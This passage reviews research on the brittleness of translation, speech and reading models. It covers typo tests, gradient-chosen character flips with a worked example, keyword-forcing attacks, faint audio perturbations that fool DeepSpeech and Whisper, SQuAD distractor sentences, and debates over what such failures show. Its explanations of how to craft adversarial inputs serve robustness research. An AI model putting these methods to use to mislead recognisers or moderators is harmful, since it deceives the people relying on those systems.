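| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

Working with letters instead of word pieces helped a little but did not solve the problem. The systems had learned to recognise sequences of letters, and a typo breaks them up.

Real mistakes in the input also reduced Google Translate's German-English score from 38.7 to 18.6, and running Google's spell-checker first raised it only to 25.0. For Czech, the spell-checker made the translations slightly worse, because it often offered a long list of possible word forms and Belinkov and Bisk always took the first one.

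The scores in the table describe a stress test, since few people make an error in every word. In a collection of Reddit posts that Peters and Martins used, an estimated 2.18% of the English words were misspelled. Belinkov and Bisk also found substantial losses at lower error rates, but ordinary users would have seen much smaller losses than the table shows.

The evidence about people is thin. One native German speaker translated one sentence with scrambled letters and had no trouble. char2char's output began "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten" and then repeated itself. This comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy human translators would lose on the whole test.

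A one-letter difference between words can be enough to cause a serious mistranslation. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) describes a 2017 case in which Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had mistaken a word for another that differed from it by one character, though nobody had tried to cause an error.

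### Finding the most damaging letter

Random typos test how well a model handles typical errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the model's parameters to find the most damaging errors. Their method extends *HotFlip* (2017), which did the same for text classifiers.

Let J be the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct translation. A higher loss means that the correct translation has become less likely. The model represents each letter as a vector, called an embedding, and the gradient g describes how J changes when that vector moves slightly in any direction. The estimated effect of replacing one letter with another is

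change in J ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · g

Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional embeddings for three letters: (0.2, 0.5) for "u", (0.6, 0.1) for "x" and (0.1, 0.9) for "o". The gradient at the position of the "u" in *Haus* is (2, −1).

For "x": (0.4, −0.4) · (2, −1) = 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2

For "o": (−0.1, 0.4) · (2, −1) = −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6

So *Haxs* should damage the translation, but *Haos* should not. If the estimate for "x" is right, *Haxs* reduces the probability of the correct translation to e^(−1.2), or about 30%, of its original value.

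Estimating the effects of replacements with the gradient is faster than calculating them exactly. A sentence of 50 letters in an alphabet of 30 has 50 × 29 = 1,450 possible single replacements. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, an exact calculation would run the model once for each replacement, while the gradient gives all the estimates after one backward pass. The estimates are approximate because the formula assumes the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' test, the estimated and actual increases had a rank correlation of 0.61, which was good enough for choosing promising changes.

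When the only aim was to spoil the translation, random letter changes worked almost as well as ones chosen using the gradient, because the system was so brittle. Replacing one letter in every word lowered German-English BLEU to 6.9 with random replacements and 4.5 with gradient-chosen ones.

The gradient helped much more when the aim was specific. To remove a particular word from the translation of a German sentence, the program needed 1.9 character changes on average, compared with 6.5 for random changes. It could also replace one word with another. Changing *Psychotherapeut* to "Psy6hothearpeiut" turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in the English output. Replacements succeeded most often when the new word was already the model's second choice, and less than a tenth as often when it was the hundredth.

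The system in this experiment was already weak. It was trained on about 210,000 sentence pairs, and even before the attack it translated *Geigenbauer* (violin maker) as "wizard maker". A person couldn't understand some of the altered inputs either. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the program rewrote *Wettbewerb* as "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no reader could recognise. Such inputs don't fit the usual idea of an adversarial input, which a human can still handle correctly.

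### Forcing words into the output

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, replaced whole words instead of letters. One of their aims was to make the output contain chosen keywords. At each position in the output, the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a score and the highest score wins. For a keyword k, the program calculates

margin = highest score of any other word − score of k

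If the best other word scores 7.1 and the keyword scores 5.0, the margin is 2.1. The program finds the position with the smallest margin and changes the input to reduce that margin. Once the margin is below zero, the keyword appears at that position.

Finding a change that breaks the system is harder in text because most vectors don't correspond to any word, so the vector the gradient points to may not be usable. Cheng and colleagues tried finding the best vector and then replacing it with the nearest real word, but all 100 attempts on a summarisation task failed. They therefore required every vector to match a real word throughout the search, and added a penalty that kept most of the sentence unchanged.

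The table shows their results for an English-German system on 500 sentences, which averaged 11.5 words.

| Aim | Success (%) | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no word in its original position | 89.4 | 3.5 |
| One chosen keyword | 100.0 | 1.8 |
| Two chosen keywords | 91.0 | 4.0 |
| Three chosen keywords | 69.6 | 5.3 |

These success rates overstate the systems' weakness, because changing 5.3 words out of 11.5 rewrites almost half the sentence. In one example, the target was *Hund sitzt* ("dog sits"), and the program changed "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes". A good translator would also use *Hund* for "dog".

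Cheng and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on 500 inputs from the summarisation task to try to show that the altered texts kept their meaning. The classification changed for only 2.2% of them. This check is weak, because a sentence can keep the same sentiment and be about something different.

They also acknowledge that these systems were harder to fool than image classifiers. An attacker can alter every pixel of a picture without anyone noticing, but a reader can see a changed word. The one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate against the transformer, a newer type of translator.

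### Translations unrelated to the source

Some failures can be triggered without using gradients or choosing a target output. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that slight changes to the source could make many common variants of the encoder-decoder design produce translations unrelated to it. Their test inserts a word into the source sentence and checks whether the translation changes drastically. It works best when the word is added at the start.

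*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) used a version of this test to find out which sentences are at risk. The researchers trained several German-English models on different subsets of the same data. They counted a sentence as memorised if models trained on it translated it much better than models that were not. They then put each of 30 common words in front of 100 highly memorised sentences and 100 other training sentences. At least one insertion produced an unrelated translation for 51 of the memorised sentences, but for only one of the others.

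A plausible explanation is that the model reproduces a memorised translation when it is given the exact source sentence, so an extra word disrupts the match. But the size of the contrast depends on how one measures memorisation. Counting only exact matches with the reference translation gave figures of 8 and 4.

Such failures were uncommon even when researchers deliberately altered the input. Xu and colleagues altered 50,000 English sentences and found 623 unrelated translations after deleting letters, 270 after capitalising the first letters of random words and 1,307 after inserting a word. The first figure is about 1.2% of all the sentences. The rate was slightly higher among sentences that the system could translate well, because the team counted failures only among those. All the sentences came from the system's training data, so the rate for new text may be different. As with Whisper's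 inventions, failures this rare would barely change an average score.

### Altered audio

An attacker can make much smaller changes to a recording than to a text, because sound varies continuously. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, took 100 short recordings and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. For every transcript, they found a faint sound that could be added to the recording to make the speech recogniser DeepSpeech output exactly those words. On average, the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech and return no words for real speech.

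DeepSpeech, like wav2vec2, labels successive slices of sound with letters and is not an encoder-decoder model. A decoder can make an error spread, but systems without one can also be vulnerable to small changes in the input.

Whisper, an encoder-decoder model, is vulnerable too. Olivier and Raj (2022) tested it on audiobook clips in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. The largest Whisper model had an error rate of 1.6% on the clean clips and 32.6% when random noise was as loud as the voice. Noise designed for each clip raised the error rate to 34.1%, even though the noise had only one ten-thousandth of the power of the speech.

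The researchers ran the same tests on a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit, which was trained on far less data than Whisper. In loud random noise, its error rate was 89.1%, against 52.0% for a Whisper model of similar size. With faint noise designed to fool the recognisers, the rates were almost equal, at 63.2% and 61.5%. Whisper's huge training set had helped it with random noise but hardly at all with the designed noise.

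Later tests found the same split. In *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), Whisper and two Nvidia recognisers, Canary and Parakeet, handled ordinary disturbances best, but wav2vec2 models better withstood noise designed to cause errors. *Muting Whisper* (2024) showed that adding a single 0.64-second sound before almost any recording could make Whisper transcribe nothing, though the same sound did not work on other systems.

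### Attackers and ordinary users

The most precise of these attacks need the model's parameters. Anyone can download Whisper's parameters, but companies such as OpenAI keep those of their leading language models private. Keeping parameters private makes an attack harder but not necessarily impossible, since an attacker may be able to query the system repeatedly or develop the attack on a similar one. Carlini and Wagner expected that their method could be extended in this way.

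They, like Olivier and Raj, fed their altered recordings directly to the recogniser as files. Playing a sound in a room adds echoes and other noise that can spoil the effect, although other researchers have developed attacks that work over the air against some recognisers.

The error rate in random noise is therefore more relevant to someone dictating a message at home. Noise designed to cause errors matters when somebody has a reason to mislead the system, for example when uploading a video whose soundtrack an automatic moderator will transcribe. The same distinction applies to text, where "simila" is a plausible typing mistake but "Psy6hothearpeiut" is not.

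### Training on noisy text

The obvious remedy is to put errors in the training data. Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN on French text with different kinds of errors and measured how well it translated into English. The mixture in the last row combined scrambled words, wrong-key typos and real mistakes.

| Training text | Clean test (BLEU) | Wrong keys | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
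| Wrong keys | 38.5 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real mistakes | 28.8 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Mixture | 37.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of error helped with that kind and hardly at all with the other. Training on a mixture of the two helped with both but lowered the score on clean text by 5.5 points. A developer who cared only about a benchmark of edited news would have had a reason to leave the errors out of the training data.

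Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided most of this loss on clean text. They kept the clean training text, which Belinkov and Bisk had replaced with noisy text, and added scrambled words, real mistakes and errors chosen by gradient. Their French system scored 37.8 on clean text, compared with 37.5 after ordinary training, and its score on real mistakes rose from 19.2 to 30.3. The Czech system lost one point on clean text. Training with gradient-chosen errors took about three times as long.

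Studies disagree about whether training on artificial errors prepares a system for real ones. Belinkov and Bisk found that it did not. In a small sample of real German mistakes, about a third were phonetic, such as *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*, which random letter changes rarely produce. But *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported a significant benefit on text with many real misspellings. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training on gradient-chosen errors alone raised the French score on real mistakes from 19.2 to 23.7, well short of what training on real mistakes achieved.

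Olivier and Raj tried a defence that adds random noise to every speech recording before Whisper transcribes it, which partly drowns out the attacker's noise. For one of the smaller Whisper models, the defence cut the error rate under attack from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised the error rate on clean recordings from 3.4% to 9.6%, a large loss of accuracy for users whom nobody is attacking.

### Newer translators

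The translation systems of 2017 and 2018 are poor evidence about those in use now. Peters and Martins compared four generations of models on the same sentences, adding plausible typing errors to between 10% and 100% of the words. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure that compares a translation with the source and a reference translation. They then fitted a straight line to the drops in score to estimate how many points each model would lose if every word contained an error.

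| English-French | Clean score | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

OPUS is a family of small models, most of them trained for a single language pair. NLLB translates between 202 languages, and Tower and GPT-3.5 are large language models. On a benchmark of clean sentences, the four systems would appear nearly equal, with only 1.1 points between the best and the worst. With swapped letters in every word, their estimated losses differ by more than 66 points. If one word in ten had swapped letters, OPUS would lose about seven points and GPT-3.5 about half a point.

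The encoder-decoder design does not by itself make a system as fragile as those of 2017. NLLB is an encoder-decoder model, and it was about as robust as Tower, a large language model. The move to large language models, which have only a decoder and treat the source as the beginning of the text to continue, may still explain part of the change. *Language Models are Good Translators* (2021) found that a decoder-only translator coped better with missing source words.

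Size and the number of languages don't fully explain the improvement either. Peters and Martins tested two multilingual models of similar size, a smaller version of NLLB (1.3 billion parameters) and M2M (1.2 billion). NLLB was robust, while M2M's performance degraded nearly as much as that of OPUS. None of the open models was trained specifically to handle errors. Large training sets probably contain many natural misspellings, but the experiments can't show whether these caused the robustness.

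The gains were smaller in some languages. For Korean-English with swapped letters, GPT-3.5's estimated loss was 20.9 points, hardly better than NLLB's 22.9.

The ranking was the same on real social media posts, but the differences were much smaller. On Reddit posts translated from English into French, OPUS scored 77.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 81.3. Reddit posts also contain slang and informal grammar, so spelling may account for only part of this gap. Peters and Martins also compared translations of original posts, mostly from Twitter, with translations of versions that people had cleaned up by hand. From English into German, the uncleaned spelling lowered OPUS's score on an automatic quality measure by 6.5 points and GPT-3.5's by only 1.2.

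Automatic spelling correction has become less useful as translators have improved. When at least half the words contained errors, a neural corrector raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points, but it slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. The corrector did almost no harm to clean sentences, but it made every system's translations of the Reddit posts worse on average, probably because it introduced more mistakes than it removed.

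The language models that won most of WMT's comparisons in 2025 are considerably stronger than GPT-3.5, which dates from 2023, and they probably handle typos at least as well. The old failures are therefore no reason to expect a current translator to fail badly because of a misspelled word. To find out whether typos hurt its translations more than a human translator's, people and machines would need to translate the same misspelled texts.

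### Newer recognisers and language models

Recognisers have also become better at handling ordinary noise. In the 2026 listening test described earlier, Whisper and Parakeet made fewer errors than people on single voices in noise. But recognisers are still vulnerable to noise designed to mislead them. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), which studies new attacks on recognisers, including some trained to resist such attacks, starts from the finding that robustness in natural conditions does not automatically protect against deliberate manipulation.

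Typing errors also harm the performance of large language models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested models of several sizes on five tasks and found that typos lowered performance on all five. Larger models scored higher but also lost accuracy.

The loss depended heavily on the task. Errors in 10% of the words barely affected the Qwen models when they had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Performance fell more on mathematical word problems. One likely reason is that a sentence usually contains several clues to its general meaning, while a calculation may depend on a single word. A model that misreads "twice" can do every other step correctly and still get the wrong answer.

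## Does failing on an adversarial input show that an ability is missing?

Researchers have often drawn a general conclusion from failures like these. The argument goes:

1. A system that understood the text would not change its answer because of this alteration.
2. The system does change its answer.
3. So it does not understand the text, and its score on the ordinary test came from something else.

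Most of the disagreement is about step 1. An alteration can change the right answer, and people who understand a text still get some questions about it wrong.

### A distracting sentence

The best-known use of the argument concerns SQuAD, a reading test built from Wikipedia passages. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a passage about John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. A system called BiDAF correctly named Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. When Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

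A program drafted these sentences from the questions. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", took a fake answer from a fixed list, and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the correct answer. In the harsher version, the program tried up to five approved sentences on each system and kept the one that hurt its performance most. In the milder version, it added one approved sentence at random.

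| Average F1 | Original passage | Random sentence added | Worst sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The middle column gives the fairer comparison, because taking the worst of five results also counts people's careless mistakes. If people carelessly miss a question 4% of the time, the chance of at least one miss in five attempts is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Jia and Liang's error counts support this explanation. When people got a question wrong only after the alteration, they had taken their answer from the added sentence 27% of the time, compared with 97% for the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

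The typos described earlier made translation systems treat two versions of the same sentence as different. Here the systems made the opposite mistake and treated a sentence with a different meaning as if it answered the question. Jia and Liang also found that when the stronger version of BiDAF kept its correct answer, the question shared a run of four words with the original passage 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% when the model was fooled. This suggests that much of the score came from matching words, which supports the second half of step 3.

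Passing such a test can mislead too. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, its score on the harsher test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers, and the score fell to 39.2. BiDAF had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

### When the argument works

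Failing on an altered input can show that an ability is missing only if the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. Jia and Liang checked 100 of BiDAF's failures by hand and found only one in which the sentence they had added could be read as answering the question.

This condition is harder to meet in translation, where almost any change to the source changes the correct output. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, point out that if researchers measure only the damage to the output, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" counts as a successful attack. They had people rate the similarity of the original and altered sentences from 0 (completely different, or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, and both well formed). They also proposed a formula:

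success = s + d

The test adds s, the similarity of the altered source to the original (from 0 to 1), to d, the fraction of its score that the translation loses. A sum above 1 means that the attack damaged the translation more than the source. For one German-English system, replacing three words freely gave 0.72 + 0.26 = 0.98, so the attack failed by this standard. Swapping letters inside three words gave 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, so that attack succeeded. However, the similarity score was an automatic measure of shared letter sequences, and it may favour letter swaps. In French, its correlation with human ratings was only 0.59.

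People also need to face the same items under comparable conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none of these. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

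The human score also depends on how the test is given. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), people answered questions about short statements with 73% accuracy when they could not look back at the statement. An earlier study had reported 90%, and the new experiment reproduced that result by letting people reread. GPT-4 scored 81%, which is better than people who could not reread but worse than those who could. The comparison with people who could reread seems fairer, since a language model has the whole text available while it answers. OpenAI's o1, a newer model, scored 100%.

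Finally, the failure should occur in more than one model. Jia and Liang developed their method on four systems and then tried it on twelve others, all of which lost many points. The result was different for meaningless ten-word strings that a program chose by trial and error. Strings chosen to fool one version of BiDAF cut its score from 75.5 to 4.8, but strings chosen to fool Match-LSTM cut that BiDAF score only to 57.1. A model's score on strings chosen for it is therefore weak evidence of how other models read.

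### Old failures and newer models

All sixteen systems date from 2017 or earlier. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), Samuel Bowman objects that researchers kept citing their failures as facts about current technology. One award-winning paper from 2020 used Jia and Liang's result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". By then, models such as BERT and XLNet, which learn from large amounts of text before training on a particular task, had replaced the systems in the experiment. Bowman compares their F1 scores:

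| Model | Year | Original | Random sentence | Worst sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

In two years, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly halved on both altered tests. The weakness remained, since adding a random sentence still lowered XLNet's score by 12 points, compared with only 3.4 points for people. But by 2020, the 2017 figures greatly overstated the problem.

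Delays in research make this mistake easy. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers analysing language models at a 2021 conference and found none that studied a model released after summer 2019. A reader of that literature would compare the successes of new models with the weaknesses of old ones. The gap between old and new models can be large. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance and the later DeBERTa scored 96%.

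Bowman accepts that hype is a problem, and cites Microsoft's 2018 translation claim as a clear case. But he worries that understatement also does harm. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Governments and researchers also can't prepare for the effects of capable systems if they underestimate what existing ones can do.

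### Tests made from one model's mistakes

Some benchmarks consist entirely of items that a particular model got wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built one such benchmark, *Adversarial NLI*, for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote statements to fool a model and saw its answer after each attempt. One text describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The statement "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field" follows from this text, but the model labeled it as neither following from the text nor contradicting it.

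At least two people besides the writer checked each mistake, and only confirmed ones went into the test set. The team then trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and repeated the process. Writers targeted BERT in the first round and successively stronger versions of RoBERTa, a model derived from BERT, in the second and third.

Bowman argues that absolute scores on such tests provide no information about ability. Any model that ever makes a mistake would score 0% on a test made only of its mistakes. A careful person could also score 0% on items where reasonable people disagree. The round-three RoBERTa gave the label the writer intended for about 83% of the statements people wrote to fool it, but scored 20.4% on the resulting test. Random guessing would score 33%, so a lack of ability alone can't explain that result.

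Testing models on items that one of them got wrong can also distort comparisons between them, as Bowman and Dahl (2021) explain in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and 30 of their 100 mistakes are the same. On a test made of A's mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores 70%, although they are equally good, because B answered 70 of those items correctly.

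In one of Nie and colleagues' results, selection reversed the ranking of two models. Both had trained on data from the first two rounds, and RoBERTa had also trained on an extra fact-checking dataset.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary test (MNLI) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.3 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa | 91.0 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |

RoBERTa did better than BERT on the ordinary test and on the items written to fool BERT, but worse on the items written to fool this version of RoBERTa, where BERT scored only at chance. The selection also affects what the test covers. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) explains that writers gradually settle on the kinds of reasoning that are hardest for the target model.

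The human checks don't provide a baseline, because the team discarded items on which the checkers rejected the writer's label. The test therefore contains items on which people agreed and one kind of model failed. The Last Translation Benchmark, which collects mistranslations by leading systems, has the same limitation when used to measure relative ability.

In 2019, the best model that Nie and colleagues tested, an XLNet trained on all three rounds, scored 48.3% on round three. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found that larger models, up to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, did much better than an older BERT but still scored no higher than 70% on that round's development items. They tested only base models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants, so these scores are a poor guide to the models of 2026. By then, developers of large language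 models had almost stopped reporting results on such tests.

Some remaining errors on inference tests may not be errors. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the largest model's wrong answers on MNLI, the ordinary test in the table, and found some ambiguity in every case. In one, 31 of 100 people had given the same answer as the model.

### Competence and performance

A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. Linguists and psychologists distinguish "competence", what someone can do under ideal conditions, from "performance", what they actually do on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) argues that researchers comparing people and machines have neglected this distinction. Millière and Rathkopf add that researchers often apply it to language models in only one direction, doubting that a good score proves competence but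 readily treating a bad score as proof that it is missing.

The way researchers test a model can hide what it has learned. They can ask the model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or compare the probabilities it gives to each. Models often score higher with the second method. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) concludes that a model may contain information about grammar that it fails to use when prompted.

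A model may also fail because it needs more computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small experimental model that had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few internal steps but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more steps.

The distinction could excuse any failure if used carelessly. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sensibly limits it by crediting a system with an ability after a failure only if something else explains the failure better than the lack of that ability. Its example is the difficulty language models have had with the letters in "strawberry". They receive the word as pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the failure seems to have more to do with how they receive the word than with poor reasoning.

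Explanations for a model's failure on an adversarial input should be tested. In one dispute, language models solved puzzles about letter sequences but did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the new puzzles required counting positions, which the models did badly. If the defenders are right, models that can run a program to count should do well on the scrambled version.

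By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, a failure can be excused if it comes from parts of the system that play no role in its successes. The failure Jia and Liang found is hard to excuse on those grounds, because BiDAF probably found many of its correct answers through the same word matching that led it to answer "Jeff Dean." Telling which sentence answers a question is also part of reading comprehension, not an incidental demand of the test.

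### Irrelevant text and current models

Newer models still lose accuracy when researchers add irrelevant information. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added sentences containing unneeded numbers to school mathematics problems in Bangla. With two such sentences, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20%. *DAGGER* (2026), also using Bangla problems, reports losses of 14.2 to 19.9 points for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and up to 40.7 points with standard prompting. The added sentences mention people and events already in the problem, so a model can't discard them simply for looking out of place.

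*Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured attention in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, as it solved simple problems with irrelevant statistics added. Attention to the irrelevant text was much higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This correlation is consistent with the text having misled the model, but it doesn't establish the cause.

In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) changed only how each problem was presented. The table gives average accuracy for five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

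| Task and change | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems: keyword-counting task added | 88.3 | 82.2 |
| Word problems: sentences shuffled within each problem | 89.5 | 76.3 |
| Word problems: sentences from several problems mixed | 89.5 | 55.1 |
| Chains of facts: one detail left to be inferred | 91.3 | 54.4 |

Adding other word problems to the prompt did little harm until there were many of them. The models had more trouble when the added problems resembled the target but needed a different operation, just as the systems Jia and Liang tested had trouble with sentences that resembled the question.

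None of these four studies reports human scores on the same altered problems. People also do worse when a problem is badly presented, and untangling several mixed-up word problems would be hard for anyone. The results show that presentation affects the models, but not whether it affects them more than it affects people.

*CogBattery* (2026) compares people and language models on a text version of the Stroop test. In the usual version, someone sees a colour word such as "red" printed in another colour and must name the colour of the ink. When word and colour conflicted, human accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, while the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. Models gave the distracting word as their answer 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. This gap was about 33 percentage points overall, but only about 9 for models with at least 27 billion parameters. Judging all language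 models by the average would therefore exaggerate the weakness of the larger ones.

The delay that Bowman described persists. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested how irrelevant numbers in mathematics problems affect Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. On the harder problems, only the smallest model clearly got worse as the researchers altered more of the examples. None of the models named in these experiments is among the strongest of late 2026, so it is still unknown how much irrelevant text affects the strongest models.

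### What a failure supports

Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Bowman limits the rule to failures because developers usually check that a new model repeats its predecessor's successes, but few people check whether it repeats the failures.

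By this rule, Jia and Liang's experiment supports the strong claim that one irrelevant sentence often misled the reading systems of 2017 when it rarely misled people, and that the systems' scores depended heavily on matching words. It doesn't show that the systems were unable to find answers, since they kept an average F1 of 46.6 with a random sentence added. It also doesn't support any claim about a model released in 2026, which would have to be tested comparably.

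For someone deciding whether to use a system, the cause of a failure may matter less than how often it will occur. A tutoring company whose pupils write problems full of irrelevant details has reason to worry about a 20% loss of accuracy, even if a different prompt would show that the model can do the mathematics.

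## Do reading benchmarks require inference across a passage?

The reading systems of 2017 could answer many SQuAD questions by matching words, partly because of how its creators built the test. Rajpurkar and colleagues took 23,215 paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and showed them to crowdworkers one at a time. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest answer to each. The researchers told workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting, but it is hard to write a question about a sentence on the screen without reusing some of its words.

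One question in the dataset is "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" The accompanying paragraph contains the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." A program can find this sentence by counting shared words, then return "Students", the word that appears in place of "Who".

Few SQuAD questions require the reader to draw a conclusion from several parts of a passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 questions by hand and found that 13.6% involved more than one sentence. Some of those were easy. In one, the answer was in a sentence beginning "They hold the UK's biggest national collection", and the reader only had to work out from an earlier sentence that "they" were galleries at the V&A museum.

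The simple statistical model with an F1 score of 51.0% picked the sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time. In most of its errors, it marked the wrong words within that sentence. It scored 72.1% when the answer was a date and 31.2% when it was a verb phrase, compared with 93.9% and 82.4% for people. The model's score also fell as the grammar of the question diverged from that of the answer sentence, but people's scores stayed about the same.

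### The systems that passed the human score

Stanford's public leaderboard uses a later version of the test, SQuAD 1.1, on which people scored higher than in the original paper.

| SQuAD 1.1 (%) | Date | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Microsoft (r-net+) | January 2018 | 82.7 | 88.5 |
| Alibaba (SLQA+) | January 2018 | 82.4 | 88.6 |
| Microsoft (nlnet) | September 2018 | 86.0 | 91.7 |
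| Google (BERT) | October 2018 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| LG (ANNA) | July 2021 | 90.6 | 95.7 |

The two systems that made headlines in January 2018 beat people on exact match but trailed them by more than 2.5 points on F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues had noted that people lost exact-match points mostly over inessential words, such as when they answered "movement of the monsoon trough" instead of "monsoon trough". A system trained on tens of thousands of workers' answers can learn where they usually start and stop highlighting, which may explain why machines passed people on exact match first.

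Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that Alibaba's model had answered more than 100,000 questions. That is the size of the whole SQuAD dataset, most of which was training material. The test questions came from about a tenth of the articles. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) quoted one of SQuAD's creators as saying that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder".

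SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that seem answerable from the paragraph but are not. A system that always returns the best-matching phrase will get all of these wrong. Still, a system passed the human score on both measures in March 2019, and by June 2021 the best F1 was 93.2%, compared with 89.5% for people. Systems have now outscored people on both versions of SQuAD, but most of the questions don't require connecting different parts of a passage.

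### Guessing the answer from half the question

Natural language inference, the task behind Adversarial NLI, seems to test reasoning more directly because a system has to compare two sentences. The two largest datasets of the late 2010s were SNLI, based on photo captions, and MultiNLI (MNLI), based on more varied texts. For both, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

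One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote:

- **Follows:** There are at least three people on a loading dock.
- **Neither:** A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family.
- **Contradicts:** A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, without the sentence it was supposed to reason from. The classifier was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two parts of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

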